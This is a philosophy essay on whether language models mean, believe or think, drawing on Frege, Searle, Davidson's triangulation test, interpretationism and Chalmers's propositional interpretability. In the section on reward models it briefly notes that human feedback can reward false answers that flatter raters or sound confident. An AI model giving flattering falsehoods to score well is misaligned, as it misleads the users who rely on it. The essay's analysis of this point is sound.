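"Dog" and "puppy" have a similarity of 0.99, while "dog" and "cat" have a similarity of 0.26. Later systems learned a list of numbers for each word by predicting missing words. Grindrod describes a well-known result in which the difference between the lists for "man" and "woman" was roughly the same as the difference between those for "king" and "queen", though nobody had told the system anything about sex or royalty.

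This differs from Frege's context principle, the rule that we should ask for the meaning of a word only in the context of a sentence, though the two may sound similar. Frege was interested in what a word contributes to the truth of a sentence. Two words can appear in similar contexts and make opposite contributions to truth. People use both "hot" and "cold" to describe soup, weather, baths and drinks, but if "The soup is hot" is true, replacing "hot" with "cold" makes it false.

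A learner might still work out what a word contributes to the truth of a sentence from the words that tend to surround it. Grindrod points out that statistical methods often uncover things that do not appear directly in the data. People write about blowing on hot soup and sending cold soup back, so a system that tracks enough surrounding words can learn to treat "hot" and "cold" differently. If the system comes to grasp each word's contribution to truth this way, it has learned what Frege had in mind, but by a method he did not describe. His principle gives no reason to expect the method to succeed.

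### Rewarding true answers

A frog that flicks its tongue at a speck of dirt has made a mistake, because evolution shaped this response for catching flies. Mollo and Millière apply similar reasoning to language models. On their account, a state inside a model can be about something in the world only if it carries information about that thing and a process of selection gave it the function of doing so. Training text provides the information, as Millière and Buckner explain, because things in the world affect what people write about them. But predicting the next token doesn't seem to give a state any function beyond language.

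Mollo and Millière argue that later training can do this. People compare a model's answers and choose the better ones, partly because they are true. Developers use these choices to train a second network, the *reward model*, to give each answer a score r. For a prompt x with a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l, training reduces this quantity:

loss = −ln σ(r(x, w) − r(x, l)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

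The loss is about 0.13 if the preferred answer scores 2 points higher than the other answer, and about 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower, and the larger loss changes the reward model more. Developers then train the language model to give answers that score well. A state that helps the language model write true sentences about rabbits could acquire the function of tracking rabbits through this training.

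However, the formula is based on which answer people preferred, not on whether it is true, and people may prefer a false answer that flatters them or sounds confident. The feedback gives a state the function of tracking rabbits only to the extent that raters know about rabbits and care whether the answer is right.

Grindrod has a different objection. Models could already write impressive text before they had any human feedback, as GPT-3 did in 2020, so it would be odd if a relatively small amount of extra training made the difference between meaning something and meaning nothing. Mollo and Millière can answer that gaining a function doesn't depend on how much something changes, since a stone becomes a doorstop when somebody starts using it to hold a door. But their theory requires the feedback to select the state that has the function. If a model already had its "rabbit" feature and the feedback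 left that feature unchanged, it isn't obvious that the feature gained a new function.

Predicting tokens may also do more than Mollo and Millière allow. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Millière and Buckner report that researchers could then read the positions of the pieces from the model's activations. When the researchers changed the colour of a piece in the model's internal record of the board, the model predicted moves that would be legal in the altered position. So the model kept track of the board and used it to predict moves.

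Later research suggests that the model relied on many separate and sometimes conflicting rules rather than one consistent method. The moves would also have been the same in another game with the same structure but different objects. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn from text how a set of things is arranged, but it doesn't solve the AND-gate problem of what makes the model's states about these things rather than others arranged the same way.

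### Meaning what you say

Suppose Sita sees something stuck in the window and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." She thinks it is the animal, but everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Most people would say that she has said something false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye take this to show that her intention settles what "bat" means here, even though her listeners would naturally understand her to mean the cricket bat. They use such cases in a general argument:

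1. Words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has the right intentions and beliefs.
2. Language models don't have these intentions and beliefs.
3. So what language models produce has no meaning.

They argue that the first premise applies beyond ambiguous words, because any set of sounds could belong to infinitely many possible languages. "Boot" can mean part of a car in Britain, but in Canada it means only something to wear. Speakers therefore have to connect their words with one set of conventions rather than another, though they needn't do so consciously. It is enough that Sita has separate concepts for the two kinds of bat, and that a thought containing one of them leads her to speak.

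People nevertheless find a model's answers meaningful and learn from them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain this by comparing a model to an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like an English sentence. We can read the trail as if someone had written it, and give it what they call *ersatz meaning*. When a chatbot writes that a bat is a mammal that can fly, we take "bat" to mean the animal because the answer is useful to us when read that way. But the ant's trail resembles a sentence only by coincidence, whereas a model writes "bat" because of how people have used the word.

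The second premise is the weaker one. Hattiangadi and Schoubye defend it partly on the grounds that a model encodes "bat" the same way whether it means the animal or the cricket bat. This is true only before the model takes the surrounding words into account, which, as Grindrod explains, is how it can treat a river bank differently from a bank that lends money. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also point out that the same kind of network can process protein sequences or brain scans, and conclude that it can't tell whether its data are language. But nerve cells use the same kind of signal for sights and sounds, and people can still tell a picture from a noise.

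Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe an unconscious intention as a link between an internal representation and what someone says. The shared features for *small* and *opposite* that led Claude to write "large" in three languages look like a simple case of this. To keep their second premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye would have to show that such features represent nothing beyond text.

The first premise is also open to doubt. Grindrod mentions Eliot Michaelson's proposal that what comes after a word can settle what the word referred to. If a model writes that a bat is stuck in the window and adds that it must have flown in at dusk, the second sentence makes clear which kind of bat the first was about. Grindrod also uses Emma Borg's point that speakers' intentions, by which Grice explained the meaning of words, may have been necessary to establish a convention but not every time someone follows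 it.

The argument from missing intentions assumes, as thought-first philosophers do, that meaning requires thought. This assumption usually favors creatures without language, because it allows them to have thoughts they can't express, but here it implies that a system without thoughts would produce meaningless sentences, however fluent. Hattiangadi and Schoubye infer that a model's words are meaningless because it lacks certain states of mind, so it would be circular to use their conclusion as evidence that it lacks those states. If a model did have the right intentions, the first premise would give no reason to deny that its words have meaning.

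### Pictures and tools

Most of these arguments concern systems trained only on text, but the leading models no longer fit that description. Many of them also learn from images. They also act through tools, for example by searching the web or running a program and reading the result.

Images bring models closer to what Harnad asked for, since a network can learn to connect the word "horse" with what horses look like, as Claude's Golden Gate Bridge feature connected words with pictures. But Searle had already considered adding cameras and microphones to his room. According to *Symbol grounding in computational systems*, he held that they would supply "just more Chinese". The man in the room would receive more symbols without knowing that they came from a camera.

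Searle is right that a picture reaches a model as numbers, just as text does, but a photograph of a horse depends on the horse, whereas a written description depends on what somebody chose to write. A model can also use tools to get corrections that text written years ago can't provide. If it predicts that a program it wrote will work, and the program fails, the error message doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

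On Mollo and Millière's theory, a model's states can be about the world without pictures or a body, and having either doesn't guarantee that they are. For example, a model could learn to write plausible captions for photographs without its training favouring true ones. On this view, using tools can help connect a model's states to the world if developers use the results in training. Rewarding a model for repairing a program so that it runs favours states that track what the program does, even if no rater reads the answer.

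## Would a language model count as a thinker on Davidson's own test?

In two essays from 1990, *Turing's Test* and *Representation and Interpretation* (both in *Problems of Rationality*), Davidson asked whether computers can think. He thought that a computer's contact with things could make all the difference to whether it thinks, provided that people could observe that contact. Searle, by contrast, thought that a camera would give the man in his Chinese room only more symbols.

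The mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950 to replace that question with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer, both out of sight, and has to say which is which. Turing predicted that by 2000 a computer would have at least a 30 percent chance of fooling an average interrogator in a five-minute interview. Language models now reliably pass short, controlled tests of this kind, according to Millière and Buckner.

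Davidson changed Turing's imitation game because Turing's version measures how well a computer imitates a person, and something might think even if nobody would mistake it for a person. In Davidson's version, the interrogator types questions to a single object and has to decide whether it is thinking.

### Whose thought is behind the answers?

Suppose the object replies in good English, and its answers fit the questions and show knowledge of the world. Davidson thought this could not be an accident. Somebody's knowledge of English and of the world must be responsible for the answers, but it may not be the object's. A person might be reading the questions and typing the replies. Even if the interrogator knows that nobody is, a programmer who understands English may have given the object rules that connect words only with other words. The answers would then have the meaning the programmer supplied,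 but the object would mean nothing by them.

The interrogator can't rule this out, because he can't see what connects the object's words with things. When we meet a person, we can assume that she learned her words in the usual way, among the things they stand for. If we don't know her language, we can watch what she says when it rains. A typed conversation with an unknown object allows neither. Davidson accepted Turing's reliance on outward evidence but complained that Turing hid too much of it. The interrogator has to bring the object into the open and watch it respond to things that both of them can observe.

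Turing wanted to separate a machine's intellect from its body, and saw little point in dressing a thinking machine in artificial flesh. Davidson replied that the body matters, because the machine must be able to perceive many of the things the interrogator perceives, and the interrogator must be able to see that it does. He didn't say how much like a person the machine would have to be. Blind people perceive the same things as sighted people, and Davidson thought that having thoughts is a matter of degree, as it is in a growing child.

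### Cogs, and a man made by lightning

We might still misjudge a machine even when we can see it. Suppose it has a camera and says "That's a dog" whenever a dog walks past. A person who did this would almost certainly have learned the word by encountering dogs, but the machine may do it only because somebody programmed it to.

Davidson explained why this matters with an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. A man has never seen or heard of a dog but has often seen *cogs*, animals that look exactly like dogs but aren't dogs. He calls them "dogs". When he meets his first real dog, he says "That's a dog". According to Davidson he is wrong, because his word applies to cogs. He behaves just as we do, and his word means something different only because of his past. Davidson concluded that a computer with no experience of dogs cannot mean *dog* by "dog", and that we have no reason to think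 it means anything.

In *Representation and Interpretation*, Davidson asked what we could take away from a person without taking away thought. He thought neither birth nor flesh was essential. If he found out Daniel Dennett was made of silicon chips, he wouldn't change his mind about Dennett's mental powers. But he thought a history was essential. He imagined lightning striking a rotten log in a swamp and producing, by chance, an exact physical copy of himself. The copy seems to recognise his friends and answers questions in what sounds like English. Davidson held that it has no thoughts, because it has never met these people or learned these words.

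This is hard to reconcile with his view that what a creature thinks can't be entirely hidden from someone who knows everything it does and would do, since the copy would do whatever Davidson would. He could answer that the interpreter must also know about the creature's past. But the copy starts acquiring a past as soon as it leaves the swamp. After a year among Davidson's friends and their dogs, it would presumably have thoughts about them, even though nobody would have noticed a change. Someone who finds this hard to believe may conclude that creatures usually come to have thoughts through their history, but that having a history isn't part of what thinking is.

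### Flight 19

Davidson's other main condition comes from his holism about belief. A computer can display the information that Alitalia Flight 19 leaves Turin for London on Tuesdays at 8:30, but he denied that it knows this, because it doesn't know what a flight is, where Turin is, or that Tuesday is a day of the week. Adding these facts one at a time would help only once the system contained much of the basic information that people have.

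Davidson thought that nothing could have just one desire, any more than it could have just one belief. He called it a metaphor to say that computers play chess, because playing chess requires wanting to win, or at least understanding winning, and that requires some idea of games, of rules, and of doing things for their own sake. An ordinary desire to win also competes with other desires, changes with experience, and fades after repeated frustration.

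None of this rules out a thinking machine. Davidson argued that a person is a physical object, so he saw no reason why people could not design and build an object exactly like one. He concluded that there is "no certain reason in principle" why a computer could not think, hope and act like a person. He set aside the possibility that only organic material works fast enough, because he thought it had no philosophical interest.

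Davidson died in 2003 and never discussed language models. Unless another author is named, the verdicts below are inferences from his writings, including his earlier claim that a thinker must interpret the speech of others.

### Interpreting Mrs Malaprop

One of Davidson's favourite examples of interpretation was Mrs Malaprop, a character in a Sheridan play who confuses long words. Suppose she points to a line in a poem and says, "This is a nice derangement of epitaphs." Her listeners can all tell that she means a nice arrangement of epithets. Davidson held that this is what her words mean on that occasion, regardless of their dictionary definitions.

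In *Struktura, intence a automatismy řeči*, Koťátko (2025) thinks a language model could manage this even if it had no beliefs or intentions. The words "derangement" and "epitaphs" are very improbable in a conversation about a poem, so the model could replace them with similar words that are probable there and reply to the resulting sentence. It might ask, for example, which epithet she finds most effective. One of the article's reviewers reported that in such cases GPT-4.5 tended to go by what the speaker meant, and DeepSeek R1 by the conventional meaning.

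Koťátko describes something close to Davidson's principle of charity. An interpreter assumes that Mrs Malaprop has said something sensible about the poem, and a model makes much the same correction when it replaces an improbable sentence with a probable one. Both text-only models and newer ones can therefore do what Davidson's interpreter does, at least in ordinary conversation.

Whether language models are *interpreting* a speaker is disputed. Davidson would say that an interpreter has to think of the speaker as having beliefs, some of which may be false. Language models get uneven results on tests of false belief, so it is unclear whether they can do this.

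Koťátko replies that people often talk without much thought too. They may keep a conversation going with whatever phrase usually comes next, without a particular proposition in mind. He concludes that we can't distinguish people from AI by saying that human speech always expresses an intention. This is true, but Davidson only needs speakers to be able to mean things, and a person making small talk can stop and say something she means.

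### A world in common

A model that only receives and produces text fails the requirement that Davidson added to Turing's test. The interrogator can tell the model that it is raining, but he can't watch it notice the rain. If he pastes in a poem with a misprint, they can both respond to the misprint, and he can see whether the model gets it right. So they share a world of a sort, but it contains only text, and nothing in it could show that the model uses the word "rain" to refer to rain.

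Current models do better. A user can show one a photograph of an animal, ask what it is, and check the answer by looking. A model that writes a program and runs it gets the same error message the user sees. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) mention Google's PaLM-E, which joins a language model to a robotic limb. When asked for a bag of potato chips, it can pick the bag out from the other objects on a counter. This is almost exactly what Davidson asked for, since anyone in the room can see what the words "potato chips" lead the robot to do.

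Some systems therefore meet the condition, but most meet it only partly. A chatbot that sees only the pictures users choose to send can't look again from another angle or point out something they have missed. Davidson also thought that large differences in mobility and in the ability to show emotion would limit how well people could understand a machine. A chatbot has no face or gestures, although it has a large vocabulary for describing feelings.

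One could object that a language model lives in its own world, built from text. The philosopher Beatrice Fazi has argued that models synthesise such worlds, and that these are coherent and self-enclosed. *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme* uses Davidson's work to argue against the idea of worlds detached from the experience people share. Davidson held that what we could not interpret is not thought, so if a model's world were really closed to us, he would take this as a reason to deny that the model thinks, not as evidence that it thinks about other things.

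### A past with dogs in it

Астапова-Вязьміна (2026), in *Тріангуляція Девідсона та штучний інтелект*, compares AI with the man made by lightning. She argues that an AI system risks remaining a "semantic zombie" without a history and a causal connection to a world it shares with people. The comparison is only partly right. The man came about by accident, but a language model can write about dogs because it was trained on what people wrote, and Goldstein and Levinstein point out that animals help to cause what people write about them.

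Davidson's wording leaves it unclear whether such a chain is enough. In one place he requires only that a thought about squid "somehow traces back causally to appropriate samples", and a text-only model's states could meet that requirement. He also allows that we can know a person through correspondence without ever seeing them. But he says that nobody understands a language without many connections between words and experiences, and that in the most basic cases thoughts must come from contact with their objects. A text-only model has no such contact, except perhaps with words and punctuation. It fails the test on the stricter reading, which better matches the example of the cogs.

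A model that has also learned from photographs has a better claim to being a thinker. It learned the word "dog" from pictures of dogs, and if those pictures had shown cogs, the word would apply to cogs. But it has seen only what photographers chose to show it, and it has never interacted with a dog, for example by calling it to see whether it came. Davidson didn't say how much contact with the world a thinker needs, and he admitted that it is unclear what kind of history each kind of thought requires.

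Developers can also copy a trained model onto thousands of machines. Each copy starts with everything the original learned, without having learned it itself, so it is a little like the man made by lightning. But the copy is the way it is because the original learned from pictures and texts, whereas Davidson's friends had no part in producing his double. If thoughts need only a causal link back to their objects, the copies have that link through the original.

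Davidson also required a thinker to be capable of learning, but developers usually stop changing a model's weights before people use it. The philosopher Grace Helton has argued that something has beliefs only if it can revise them in response to strong evidence. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that a model can learn within a conversation. If you tell it the nationalities of Einstein and Gandhi and then name Marie Curie, it will work out that you want her nationality. It can also accept a correction and continue from there. They admit that it doesn't carry this over to its next conversation, but people forget things too. People don't forget everything between conversations, though, so this answer shows that models can learn, but not that they build up a history with the people they talk to. Some systems have added memory modules, which could help them do so.

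### Beliefs that fit together

Language models easily meet one part of Davidson's holism, the requirement to have a great deal of connected information. The timetable computer didn't know what Turin was, but a current chatbot can answer questions about where it is, how to get there, and what happens if you arrive on Wednesday for a Tuesday flight. If that were enough, even a text-only model would qualify as a thinker.

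But the information also has to be coherent. If a woman believes that Tahiti is east of Honolulu, she should believe that Honolulu is west of Tahiti. Davidson thought that if something breaks too many such connections, we can no longer say what it believes.

*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) describes an experiment on a model called GPT-J. Researchers changed the part of the model that seemed to store the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, so that it would output "Rome" instead. The altered model also produced advice to fly to Rome to see the tower, which looks like a change of belief. But when the researchers gave it the words "Rome has a tower called", it didn't complete them with "the Eiffel Tower". A person who thought the tower was in Rome would normally make the connection in both directions. GPT-J is an old model, and the gap may be due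 to the method used to change it. Still, this is the right sort of test, because it checks for the consequences of a belief and not just the sentence that states it.

Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability perhaps the most serious objection to saying that models have beliefs and desires. A small change in the wording of a question can lead a model to behave very differently. They suggest that each conversation may produce a separate agent, so the one that plays chess with you wants to win and doesn't care about poetry, while the one that writes your poem cares about the poem and not about chess. This would explain the instability, but Davidson couldn't accept it, because he thought nothing could want to win at chess if it wanted nothing else. They also suggest that a model may have one steady goal, such as pleasing the user, but this faces a similar objection unless the model also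 has goals that can conflict with that one.

Current models fall furthest short on desires. Users set most of a model's goals, and Goldstein and Levinstein describe the rest as possibly a patchwork left by different stages of training and by instructions. An employee can want to finish a report because her manager asked for it, so a goal that comes from someone else can still be a desire. But she also wants to get home, to be paid, and not to look foolish, and we learn how much the report matters to her by seeing what she gives up for it. Millière and Buckner report a similar requirement from the philosopher Patrick Butlin, who thinks that a system has desires only if it reasons with its goals and has learned a coherent set of them. Most systems called AI agents don't meet this requirement.

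A text-only model would not count as a thinker on Davidson's test, however well it wrote, because nobody could watch it respond to anything but text. A current model comes much closer. The best candidate would control a robot, remember what had happened to it, and spend months among the same people. Davidson's essays give no reason to rule out in advance that such a machine could think, and the main doubt would be whether it wanted anything.

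### Interpretationists who ask for less

Other interpretationists don't require a history or a body. As Goldstein and Levinstein present the view, a system desires the goals that its actions promote, and it believes whatever would have to be true for those actions to promote them. A model that can only write might still have beliefs and desires in this sense. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that a human who could only ever act by typing could have both, so being limited to text doesn't rule them out in principle.

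Goldstein and Levinstein draw some of their evidence from games. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. An early ChatGPT model tended to make more generous offers if it had previously been the player responding to an offer. A better example is a coding agent, a model that works on software over many steps. It writes a plan, changes several files, runs tests, and tries something else when they fail. It is natural to say that the agent believes the fault is in a certain file and wants the tests to pass. Goldstein and Levinstein still call the evidence inconclusive, mainly because they don't know how well such plans would hold up if the instructions changed.

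Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever give a shorter argument, which Millière and Buckner summarise. They argue that we say ChatGPT answered our question, and that we are generally right about when somebody has answered a question. Answering a question requires beliefs and intentions, so ChatGPT must have both. Koťátko predicts that if people routinely argue with chatbots and weigh their replies, it will come to seem absurd to deny that chatbots make assertions. Philosophers who objected would be objecting to ordinary language, because experts don't define "assertion" for the rest of us as they do "arthritis".

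Koťátko may be right about how people will talk. But if we come to call any suitable reply an answer, it will no longer be obvious that answering requires beliefs and intentions, and Cappelen and Dever's argument needs that premise. Davidson had made the same point about chess computers. We say that they play, but this doesn't show that they want to win.

In *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, DeVita (2026) objects that interpretationism ascribes minds much too freely. We can explain a robot vacuum cleaner's movements by saying that it wants to find the dust, but it doesn't want anything. The same approach leads us to say that Claude wants to help. Such explanations may predict behaviour well, but they suggest that machines have the same kind of states as animals, when a machine's states may be quite different. A language model's apparent knowledge might be a way of retrieving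 information unlike anything in us.

This is a good objection to anyone who thinks that successful prediction is enough. It is weaker against Davidson, who would agree about the vacuum cleaner because it has no network of other beliefs and desires. He said much the same about heat-seeking missiles. DeVita also argues that AI systems lack the architecture behind the psychology of living things. Davidson didn't think it mattered whether Dennett was made of silicon, so he would ask why architecture matters if the system does everything else that a thinker does.

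DeVita proposes to describe AI systems with *cognitive graphs* instead. For something like knowledge, the graph is:

query → information base → output

For something like belief, the output also includes an estimate of certainty between 0 and 1. For something like desire, the system ranks its possible outputs by how well they serve a goal. These descriptions avoid loaded words but leave out the difference Davidson cared about. The graph for knowledge fits the computer that looked up Flight 19 as well as it fits a chatbot that can explain what a flight is.

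### Reading thoughts from the inside

Davidson's interpreter watches what an object does and doesn't look inside it. Davidson argued that even complete knowledge of a machine's program would not reveal what the machine thinks. Like Searle's book of rules, a program doesn't specify what its symbols stand for. And someone who copied a person molecule by molecule could know everything about the copy's biology and have no idea what it was thinking.

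Chalmers is more hopeful. He contrasts Davidson with the philosopher David Lewis. In 1974, Lewis imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and has to work out what Karl believes, wants and means. Nobody will ever know that much about a person, but researchers can know nearly everything about the computations in a language model. Chalmers would like them to build a *thought log*, a running list of a system's propositional attitudes. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, 80 percent confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move.

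Logging which concepts are active wouldn't be enough. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, the system might be representing that it should kill humans or that it shouldn't. And if it represents that a group of people is often refused loans, it matters a great deal whether the system believes this or is trying to bring it about.

Chalmers avoids the dispute about minds by speaking of *generalised* propositional attitudes, which even a thermostat can have when it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of 70. DeVita objects that a similar proposal of Chalmers's, in which models have "quasi-beliefs", gives explanations that are psychological in name only. But a log of such attitudes could still help someone predict what a machine will do next, even if it left open whether the machine thinks.

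Davidson's objection to reading thoughts from a program also has less force here than it seems to, because Chalmers would let the interpreter use facts about a system's history and surroundings, which Davidson said a program leaves out. Telling one attitude from another is harder. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, point out that believing something is different from merely *accepting* it, which means treating it as settled for some purpose. A lawyer preparing a defence may accept that her client is innocent without believing it. Either state would guide what she writes and fit with what else she says in court, so if a probe found a record of "innocent" in her head, we still could not tell whether she believed it or merely accepted it.

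To find out, we would have to see what she does in other situations, for instance whether she would leave her children with him. Friedman and Duede conclude that researchers should test models in the same way, by varying the evidence and the practical stakes to see whether a model keeps treating the same things as true. Davidson's interrogator, who can see the object and has plenty of time, could do this without looking at the model's weights.
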